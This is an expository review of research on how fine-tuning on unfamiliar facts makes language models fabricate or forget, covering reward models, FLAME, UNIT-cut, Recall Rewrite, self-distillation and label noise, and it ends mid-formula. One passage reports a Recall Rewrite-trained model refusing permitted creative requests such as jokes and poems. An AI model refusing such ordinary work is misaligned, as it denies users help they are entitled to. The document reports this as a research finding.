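Developers often score long answers with a reward model instead of an answer key. A reward model is a fine-tuned language model with gaps in its knowledge, so it should also make blind guesses about unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues tested this by training reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct. The reward model learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and low scores when all of them were incorrect, whether or not the answers it was scoring were true.

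Reward models probably do more harm by overrating unfamiliar claims than by underrating them. Suppose a biography earns two points for each true claim and loses three for each false one. If the reward model underrates an unfamiliar claim, the model in training may leave out something true, but if it overrates the claim, reinforcement learning rewards the model for inventing more claims like it.

Ordinary training data can easily produce the second problem. If the answers come from a source that knows more than the reward model, they contain true claims that the reward model cannot verify. Even if the annotators are right to give these claims high scores, the reward model learns from them that claims it knows nothing about tend to be true.

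Kang and colleagues' remedy is a conservative reward model, which tends to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They fine-tune a base model for the task, have it write answers, grade those answers for truth, and use the grades to train a reward model built from the same base model. Since the two models lack the same knowledge, the fine-tuned model tends to make false claims about things that are also unfamiliar to the reward model. Most unfamiliar examples in the reward model's training data therefore have low scores.

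They tested this on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. The grades came from FActScore, a program that splits an answer into single claims and checks each against retrieved text. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same prompts. The standard model greatly overestimated the rewards of unfamiliar answers, while the conservative reward model did not.

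| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model stated about as many true claims as the one trained with the standard reward model, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still slightly wrong but much closer.

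The remedy requires developers to collect new data for each base model, because different models make different mistakes. It also requires accurate grades. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 graded examples per reward model and task. That is far fewer than grading every answer during reinforcement learning would take, but a grader who cannot tell true claims from false ones could not grade them accurately.

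### More accurate labels, less accurate models

The argument about imitation implies that more accurate labels can make a model less accurate if the improvement comes from facts the model lacks. Lin and colleagues found this while developing FLAME, the method in which a model writes its own training answers.

In one experiment, the base model Llama 2 7B wrote two biographies of each of 500 people, one from its own knowledge and one with access to retrieved documents. On a separate set of 183 people, retrieval raised the average share of supported claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet when writing without documents, a model fine-tuned on the retrieval-based biographies scored only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a model fine-tuned on those written from the model's own knowledge.

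That gap is small, but a second experiment produced a much larger one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. When both answers came from the model and were ranked by FActScore, the trained model scored 41.6%. When the preferred answer was the retrieval-based biography and the rejected one was the model's own, the score fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained 34.9 false claims, compared with 20.7 when both answers were the model's own.

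Unfamiliar facts may not explain all of this drop. The less accurate model also wrote longer biographies, with about 48 claims each instead of 36, so it may have learned that more detail is preferred. In either case, it learned to add details it had no basis for, even though its training examples were more accurate than its own writing.

FLAME applies this lesson to general instructions. A model first decides whether each prompt calls for facts. The base model writes the training answers for prompts that do, guided by five human-written examples, and the other prompts keep their human answers. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the biography score after supervised fine-tuning from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The base model had scored 53.1% when prompted with sample biographies, so FLAME did not fully preserve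 its accuracy.

### Removing the claims a model is unsure of

Replacing a whole human answer discards good material along with the unfamiliar facts. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents UNIT-cut, a method that removes individual claims instead. It splits each human answer into claims, measures the base model's uncertainty about each one, and deletes the most uncertain quarter. Another language model then rewrites the remaining claims into a fluent answer.

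The measure of uncertainty is called claim-conditioned probability. At each token of a claim, the method takes the base model's most likely alternatives, and a second model sorts them into those that preserve the meaning, those that contradict it, and those that change the subject. The token's score is the probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning, divided by the combined probability of those that preserve or contradict it. Suppose the claim gives the population of Paris as two million, and the base model puts 60% on wordings of that figure, 30% on other figures and 10% on unrelated continuations. The score is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The uncertainty of the claim is 1 minus the product of all its token scores.

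Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on mixtures of two sets of human-written answers. Removing uncertain claims from the training answers made the models more truthful in all 32 comparisons. When the models were trained on all of LFRQA, a set of expert-style answers in fields such as finance and biomedicine, the removal raised the share of true claims in biographies from about 50% to 71% for Llama and to 54% for Qwen. A GPT-4o judge, told to ignore whether answers were true, rated Llama's answers less informative after the removal in every comparison and Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16.

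UNIT-cut always deletes a quarter of the claims, regardless of how many the model has already learned. It will therefore delete some learned facts from a well-informed model's training set and leave some unlearned ones in a poorly informed model's. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to truth. A variant called UNIT-ref leaves the human answer intact and adds a section listing the claims the model is unsure of. The trained models learned to flag uncertain claims fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%, where chance is 50%. But when Wu and colleagues checked whether the flagged claims were false, balanced accuracy was only 50% to 55%. Even with the best possible threshold, it rarely exceeded 65%.

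### Removing the claims a model cannot recall

Becker and colleagues use the term knowledge-aligned fine-tuning for all methods that fit the training answers to what the base model knows. They compared FLAME and UNIT-cut with two methods of their own, using the same base model (Qwen3-4B-Base) and the same crowd-sourced prompts from Open Assistant.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, uses the repeated questioning described earlier to sort claims into known and unknown. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rewrites each human answer without the unknown claims and replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. This turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals and shortened the rest from an average of 18.5 claims to 16.5.

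Recall Rewrite sorts claims without regard to whether they are true. One contributor correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked, the base model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten attempts, so Recall Rewrite deleted the claim. If the contributor had written 27%, Recall Rewrite would presumably have kept the false claim.

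Becker and colleagues' other method, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's own answers, as FLAME does, but deletes any claim that Wikipedia does not support. They tested all the models on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, a set of 500 entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training answers | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Share of claims supported (biographies) | Share of claims supported (WildHalu) |
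|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies by 20 percentage points, but it also made the model refuse to write about half the people and halved the number of supported claims. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, or about 49% true. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56% true. Roughly 12 of the 20 points therefore come from refusing to write about people who are harder to write about, and the other eight from more accurate biographies of the rest.

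Recall Rewrite mostly declined to write about people whom the model trained on the original answers described inaccurately. That model wrote biographies of 248 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite declined, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. It wrote a mostly correct biography of only one of these people, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Recall Rewrite chose what to refuse less well on WildHalu. For example, it declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 claims in the other model's description were correct.

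The Recall Rewrite model refused some requests that didn't depend on knowledge. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training set included a refusal to tell a funny joke, because the rewriting model sometimes cited a lack of information when none was needed. Rewriting turned seven training answers into refusals even though the method had removed no claims from them.

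UNIT-cut is arguably the better choice for many uses, because it raised the share of supported claims by nine points while losing almost no supported claims. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in Recall Rewrite's training set from 302 to 100, its share of supported claims in biographies fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore depends heavily on how many refusals its training set contains, as well as on how well it identifies unknown claims.

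FLAME's failure here conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who used a model with 70 billion parameters. Becker and colleagues used one with 4 billion, and the smaller model may well write more false claims into its own training answers. Evidence Rewrite's better score fits this explanation, but it does not show that false labels caused FLAME's failure, because a claim that a model fabricates is usually both false and unsupported by anything it has learned.

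### Half the unknown claims do most of the damage

The methods differ in many ways, so Becker and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They kept the same prompts, 1,777 answered examples and 302 refusals, and varied only which claims stayed in the answers. Of the claims that required knowledge, all, half or none were known.

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Share of claims supported (biographies) | Share of claims supported (WildHalu) |
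|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Raising the share of known claims from zero to 50% barely changed accuracy, although it did increase the number of true claims the model stated. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came between 50% and 100%. If each unknown claim did a little harm, accuracy should have risen more steadily.

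The blind guess suggests an explanation. When every claim in the answers is known, refusals are almost the only training examples that show the model what to do when it lacks knowledge. When half the claims are unknown, up to 1,777 examples train it to answer anyway, nearly six times the 302 that train it to refuse. This fits the refusal counts, since all three models were trained on the same number of refusals but only the one trained on known claims refused often.

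A threshold this sharp would be a problem for developers, who can never remove every unknown claim. The rest of the evidence is less discouraging. UNIT-cut gained nine points with an imperfect filter and hardly any refusals. The model trained on the original human answers, in which 79% of the relevant claims were known, scored 36.0%, lower than the model trained on no known claims. The original training set was larger, had longer answers and lacked the 302 added refusals, so those differences must also matter.

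The controlled test also has two weaknesses. Because unknown claims are rarer, answers in the fully unknown set averaged 12.6 claims, compared with 16.5 in the fully known set. Becker and colleagues also did not check whether the contributors' claims were true before sorting them. A contributor's mistake is probably harder for a model to recall than a well-known fact, so the unknown claims may include more false ones. This test may therefore partly measure the annotators' ignorance as well as the model's, unlike the TriviaQA test.

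Becker and colleagues repeated the main comparison, but not the controlled test, on another base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite again raised the share of supported claims in biographies, from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

### Letting the model reveal its gaps

Recall Rewrite cost only about $44 to run on this small dataset, but it has to test every claim separately. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simpler way to probe a model's knowledge. The paper's principle is that training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

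The developers took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They then sampled several answers from the model without showing it the passage. Llama 3 itself used the passage to score whether each answer was correct, and separately scored whether it was informative. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training label for that question.

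This procedure puts "I don't know" labels on questions the model itself gets wrong, which is where Kang and colleagues found that they work. Annotators don't have to guess what the model knows, and developers can repeat the procedure for each new model. Labeling only the questions the model consistently gets wrong should also avoid teaching it to say "I don't know" about facts it recalls only some of the time.

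The judge uses the passage as its answer key, but someone may not have checked the passage for accuracy. If a web page contains a mistake, the judge will approve an answer that repeats it and reject one that corrects it. The developers acknowledged that pretraining data is not always correct or consistent. For sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common, they collected a limited set of labelled examples instead.

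## How learning new facts damages old ones

Teaching a model to refuse helps with questions it could never answer, but fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also cause factual forgetting, where the model loses correct answers it used to give. Researchers detect this by asking about facts that the model could recall before fine-tuning and that are not in the fine-tuning data.

### Slow to learn, then harmful

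To study forgetting, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions of 12 types, such as where a person was born or what a country's capital is. They kept the training set's size and mix of question types constant and varied only the share of Unknown examples, which the model had failed in all 170 attempts. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, enough for it to fit every example. No person or place appeared in both the training and test sets.

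The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had fitted most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model fitted the rest.

At the peak, removing every Unknown example from the training set made almost no difference, so up to that point they had done little harm or good. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full mix did clearly worse than models trained on its Known part alone. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

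Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (*N*_known / |*D*|) − 8.3 × (*N*_unknown / |*D*|).

Here *N*_known and *N*_unknown are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted so far, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (*R*² = 0.86). If half the examples are Unknown, fitting all of them should lower test accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. When the model was trained on such a set, test accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the end.

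These totals understate the damage, because a third of the test questions were Unknown from the start and the models almost always got them wrong. The loss is easier to see on HighlyKnown questions, which the original model answered correctly with every prompt.

| Training examples | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, after 50 epochs |
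|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at its best epoch. It later lost about 40 points on facts that no training label had mentioned.

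### The value of half-known facts

Training on MaybeKnown examples, which the model gets right with only some prompts, gave better results than training on HighlyKnown examples, which it always gets right. At the best epoch, accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions was 69.9% rather than 60.1%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was barely lower. MaybeKnown examples may teach the model to give answers it sometimes misses, whereas it has little to gain from practising answers it already gives reliably.

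When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 16% to below 5%. It fell only to about 14% when the training also included Unknown facts. A developer who trains a model only on facts it recalls perfectly may therefore make its weaker knowledge harder to retrieve.

### Stopping early, filtering and relabelling

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on the development set peaks, makes Unknown examples nearly harmless without anyone having to identify them. However, the development set needs questions with reliable answers, and a training set that covers many tasks may not have one stopping point that suits them all.

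Filtering out the Unknown examples also prevents most of the decline, even in long training runs, but finding them takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers to classify their dataset.

They also replaced the labels on Unknown examples with "I don't know" in a training set where half the examples were Unknown. After 50 epochs, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 34% of all test questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% right and 61% wrong for the model trained on the original labels. The new labels reduced correct answers by about four percentage points and wrong answers by 40, as we would expect from the imitation argument.

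### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it mainly on other HighlyKnown facts because forgetting is easier to measure on those. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% within two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions.

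The researchers then limited training to certain parts of the network. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and appear to store much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
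| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All layers, known facts only | None in training set | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned how to answer, getting 94.6% of the known training questions right. This could be an advantage with unverified labels, since the model learns the form of the answers without absorbing claims nobody has checked. In Kaplan and colleagues' figures, training the whole attention block did slightly better than training any single component of it, which contradicts their claim that only training a single component prevents forgetting.

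If developers do want the model to learn the new facts, they can use self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. The loss has two parts:

*L*(θ) = *L*_task(θ) + λ *L*_distill(θ; θ_*i*).

The first part is the ordinary loss on the labels. The second compares the model in training, with parameters θ, to a frozen copy from epoch *i*, called the teacher. At each token position in the training examples, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions and then averages over positions:

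*L*_distill = average of τ² Σ_*v* *p*_teacher(*v*) ln [*p*_teacher(*v*) / *p*_θ(*v*)].

The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. The temperature τ controls how sharply both distributions concentrate probability on their most likely tokens, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose, leaving temperature aside, that the teacher gives "Italy" a probability of 0.9 and "Greece" 0.1, while the model in training has drifted to 0.5 for each. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

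Kaplan and colleagues trained the teacher for one epoch on known facts so that it learned the question format, and then froze it. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, held-out accuracy fell only about two points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Methods that instead limited how much the parameters changed left held-out accuracy between 80% and 84%.

In another test on invented places, comparing only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position protected old facts about as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens gave no protection. Self-distillation seems to preserve the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece.

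Self-distillation on the new facts alone does not preserve all of a model's abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small assistants on facts from technical and biomedical documents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their scores on five general tests by an average of 28.1 points, partly because the models began to answer everything briefly. When asked to write a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

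Applying a distillation penalty to the new-fact answers reduced the average loss only to 20.6 points. Shi and colleagues then had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions and applied the penalty to those answers instead. The loss fell to 2.4 points, and the models learned about as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues used a weaker penalty than Kaplan and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that developers need to apply self-distillation to the kinds of request they want to protect.

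### Forgetting on ordinary instructions

Because lists of short facts are unusual training data, Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 examples from the dataset used to train Alpaca. The answers in that dataset were written by a model and mention facts only in passing. The researchers tested forgetting on 229 questions that Qwen had reliably answered before training.

Accuracy on these questions rose from 82.1% to a peak of 86.9% after three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, then fell to 79.5% after five. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention layers changed. For 200 instructions, a judge model compared the fine-tuned model's answer with a reference answer. It picked the fine-tuned model's answer 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. The scores vary by a point or two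 between runs, so self-distillation did not measurably reduce answer quality.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 2.6 points compared with the original model, or six questions out of 229, so the 7.4-point drop from the peak overstates the damage. The timing of the loss may matter more in practice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced its most preferred answers after four epochs, and a developer who stopped training then would have a model whose factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%.

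### Three explanations for forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that their model had learned a habit of answering without grounds. They noted as evidence that the damage spread to types of question missing from the training set. Learning where places are located, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The losses reached six points on the missing types, compared with 14 on the types in the training set.

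A second explanation is limited capacity. If a network can store only so many facts, new ones may push out old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts fairly evenly. A third is interference, in which learning a fact changes the model's answers about things it represents in a similar way. In that case, the damage should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

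Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by inventing places and assigning each to a country. They built some names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the models learned all of them in every case.

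Learning a million facts about invented places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Learning facts about random identifiers lowered it by zero to four points, regardless of the number of facts. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each group were to its representations of real cities. A similarity of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

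| Names of the 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple capacity limit does not explain these results, because a million facts about identifiers should also use up that capacity. A general habit of answering doesn't explain them well either, because each set trained the model to give the same number of answers it had no grounds for.

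The content of the labels made little difference. With a million name-like places, the model lost 38 to 41 points whether the labels were real countries, invented countries or random strings. This suggests that an annotator who guesses the country of an obscure town does about as much damage to the model's other knowledge as one who looks it up, provided the model didn't already know the answer. But the experiment did not compare true and false labels for real towns.

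The identifiers are also easy to tell apart from real places, so a narrower version of the habit explanation is possible, in which the model learns to guess only when it sees a string beginning "Loc_". Kang and colleagues showed that a model can learn to respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar questions. A habit like this would affect answers about Milan more if the unfamiliar names looked more like "Milan".

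Kaplan and colleagues also have some evidence for interference that does not depend on the model's answers. They measured how much its internal representations of the held-out places changed during training. The change was about 5% after the first epoch with either kind of name. It stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like names, unless the researchers used self-distillation. This fits interference better than a narrow habit, although learning a habit could also change representations. The results are strong evidence against a general habit as the cause of forgetting, but weaker evidence against a selective one.

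### How Bergadena can displace Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues model factual recall as an associative memory. The model represents each subject *x* by a list of numbers *k*_*x*, called its key, and each possible answer *y* by another list, *u*_*y*. The memory *W* adds together all the stored pairs of key and answer. To recall a fact, the model computes a score for each answer and picks the highest:

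*s*_*y*(*x*) = *u*_*y*ᵀ *W* *k*_*x*.

For Milan, this should give Italy the highest score. Because the keys of different places overlap, the scores for Milan also include traces of what the model has stored about other places. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes Milan's score for answer *y* by approximately

η ⟨*u*_*y*, *u*_Greece − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_Bergadena, *k*_Milan⟩.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and *ū* is the average of the answers, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns each one for Bergadena. Each pair of angle brackets measures how closely two lists of numbers align, the first for the answers and the second for the two places.

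Suppose the model scores Italy 2 higher than Greece for Milan, and training raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 3 for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.71, Greece gains 2.13 on Italy in Milan's scores, so the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place were an identifier with an overlap of 0.45, Greece would gain only 1.35, and the model would still place Milan in Italy.

In practice, each new fact has a much smaller effect, and the effects of facts about different countries partly cancel out. The total disturbance therefore grows with √*S*, where *S* is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting rises as the ratio *m* / (η√(*S*/*d*)) falls, where *m* is the correct answer's original lead and *d* is the number of dimensions. Facts with a small lead should be the easiest to lose, which matches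 the larger drop on MaybeKnown questions.

The formula works less well when the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places cannot give more than 10,000, because a squared similarity is at most 1. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about four points, while the name-like places caused a drop of ten. The similarity measure probably includes features shared by almost any text, which would make the identifiers seem more similar to real cities than they are in recall. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

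### Which questions suffer most

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how the damage spreads from one kind of question to another. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

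When the researchers replaced the known people with unknown ones for a single attribute, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half on average. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell only slightly, probably because the training data still included known people for those attributes. On real-world questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on the attribute.

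Keeping a few known people for an attribute protected accuracy considerably. When the researchers replaced only some of them with unknown people, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people dominated. It fell sharply, even with few unknown people, when the researchers left out the remaining known ones. Part of this difference may be because leaving them out gave the model less practice with that kind of question.

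Training on a reasoning task damaged one related ability but not another. The model had to recall a person's subject and pick out every other letter of its first word, so that "Dentistry" became "DNITY". Training on this task with unknown people cut accuracy on it from 70.7% to 14.1%. Accuracy at naming a person's subject also fell, from 29.7% to 19.0%, but the model got no worse at working out which academic field the subject belongs to.

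Dang and colleagues suspected that shared wording was responsible, and tested this by rewriting the reasoning questions. Some rewrites changed the meaning but hardly any of the words, such as replacing "odd" with "even" in a question about a birth year. Training on the original task with unknown people lowered accuracy on these rewrites by 16.6 points. It lowered accuracy by only 6.7 points on rewrites that kept the meaning but changed most of the words.

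Kaplan and colleagues asked about identifiers and real places in exactly the same words, so shared wording alone can't explain forgetting. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the known and unknown people all had an English first name and a Chinese surname. The damage may therefore depend on how closely both the subject and the question resemble what the model learned before.

A single text can cause this kind of leak. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on one text featuring the colour vermilion. The model then gave "vermilion" as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand, replacing answers it had previously given with confidence. These subjects have little in common, but the questions were all about colour.

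### Lost or out of reach

Gekhman and colleagues noted that a model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning might still hold the fact but fail to produce it. Their experiment could not distinguish this from losing the fact.

There is now evidence that models still store some of the facts they appear to have forgotten. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown people and then, in the last fifth of training, on known ones. Its accuracy on other known people came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. The late examples helped even with attributes they didn't cover, so they must have made existing facts easier to recall rather than teaching them again. Training on unknown people had also reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and the late examples increased it.

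*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that in a controlled recall task, a model's accuracy on old facts collapsed when training on new ones began, recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and then declined more slowly. The new training data contained none of the old facts, so those the model recovered must have survived the collapse.

Whether the models recovered the old facts depended on where the new answers lay, and a different choice of answers produced steady forgetting instead. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the type of answer makes little difference. Their models also showed no such recovery, so it may depend on conditions that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet.

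### What remains of the imitation argument

These results weaken the claim that models forget because they have learned a general habit of answering. They are much less relevant to the original imitation argument, which concerns questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting on facts the model had known at least weakly before training, so a model could pass their test while making up an answer to every question beyond its knowledge.

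Gekhman and colleagues tested questions the model could not answer, but their scores do not establish whether training on Unknown facts makes fabrication worse. At their best epochs, the models trained only on HighlyKnown facts and only on Unknown facts each answered 0.6% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Neither training set included "I don't know" as a label, so both models presumably gave false answers to almost all the rest. Training on known facts alone was therefore not enough to prevent fabrication. Unknown facts might still have made the false answers more confident, or harder to suppress when the model had the option to abstain, but the experiment did not measure either effect.

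The model that Becker and colleagues trained on recallable claims and added refusals gives more direct evidence. They asked it equal numbers of questions about invented and real concepts. It refused 66% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% for the model trained on the original human answers. It also wrongly refused about 27% of the questions about real concepts, compared with 12% for the other model. Their controlled test with a constant number of refusals showed that the refusals added to the training data explain only part of this increase.

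That controlled test also suggests that including known facts in training affects fabrication and forgetting differently. Becker and colleagues found that making half the claims known improved accuracy almost not at all, whereas Dang and colleagues found that keeping some known facts prevented much of the forgetting. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a difference.

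Fabrication can also begin before any annotator is involved. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. During this pretraining, as soon as the models began to learn facts about individual people, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on new people, the facts already stored in the models' feed-forward layers quickly deteriorated.

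## When wrong labels cancel out and when they do not

In the forgetting experiments, the content of the new labels hardly affected what a model forgot elsewhere. The content matters much more for the questions the labels answer, because a model trained on false answers may learn to give them.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the probability a model gives each answer matches that answer's share of the labels, whether or not the labels are true. If 80% of annotators label a medical myth as true, the model with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 80%.

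The harm from wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Random errors, such as misclicks, are unrelated to what a question is about. Annotators share systematic errors and repeat them on the same kinds of question, as when they wrongly believe that Belmopan is the capital of a district in Belize.

### Random errors

Let *p* be the probability that "true" is the right answer, given everything the model can see. If annotators give the opposite of the right answer at a rate *r* on every question, they write "true" with probability

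*a* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p*(1 − 2*r*) + *r*.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *a* − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½). If *r* is below one half, *a* and *p* lie on the same side of one half, so annotators still write the more likely answer more often. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3, they write "true" 66% of the time. A model trained on enough of these labels still answers "true", but with 66% confidence instead of 90%. Random errors therefore damage calibration even at rates far too low to change which answer the model picks. If *r* is exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and if it is higher, the model learns the wrong answers.

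Training can tolerate more wrong labels when questions have more options. Suppose a question has *K* options, a fraction *r* of its labels are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The right answer then gets 1 − *r* of the labels, and each wrong answer gets *r*/(*K* − 1). The right answer is the most common label as long as *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 75% for a four-option exam. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, given unlimited data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below this limit.

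Annotators may also err more in one direction than the other. If they accept every true claim and 60% of false ones, they label a claim "true" with probability 0.6 + 0.4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the claim is true. This never falls below 0.6, so a model that copies them accepts every claim when the cut-off is 0.5. The model still ranks likely claims above unlikely ones, and a developer could correct its verdicts by raising the cut-off to 0.8. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting telescope data, points out that finding this threshold is the only difficulty when error rates depend only on the true answer.

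### A loss that corrects for the errors

In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct the loss itself. Let ρ₊ be the share of true claims that annotators label "false", and ρ₋ the share of false claims that they label "true". If ℓ(true) and ℓ(false) are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected loss for a claim labelled "true" is

[(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(true) − ρ₊ ℓ(false)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

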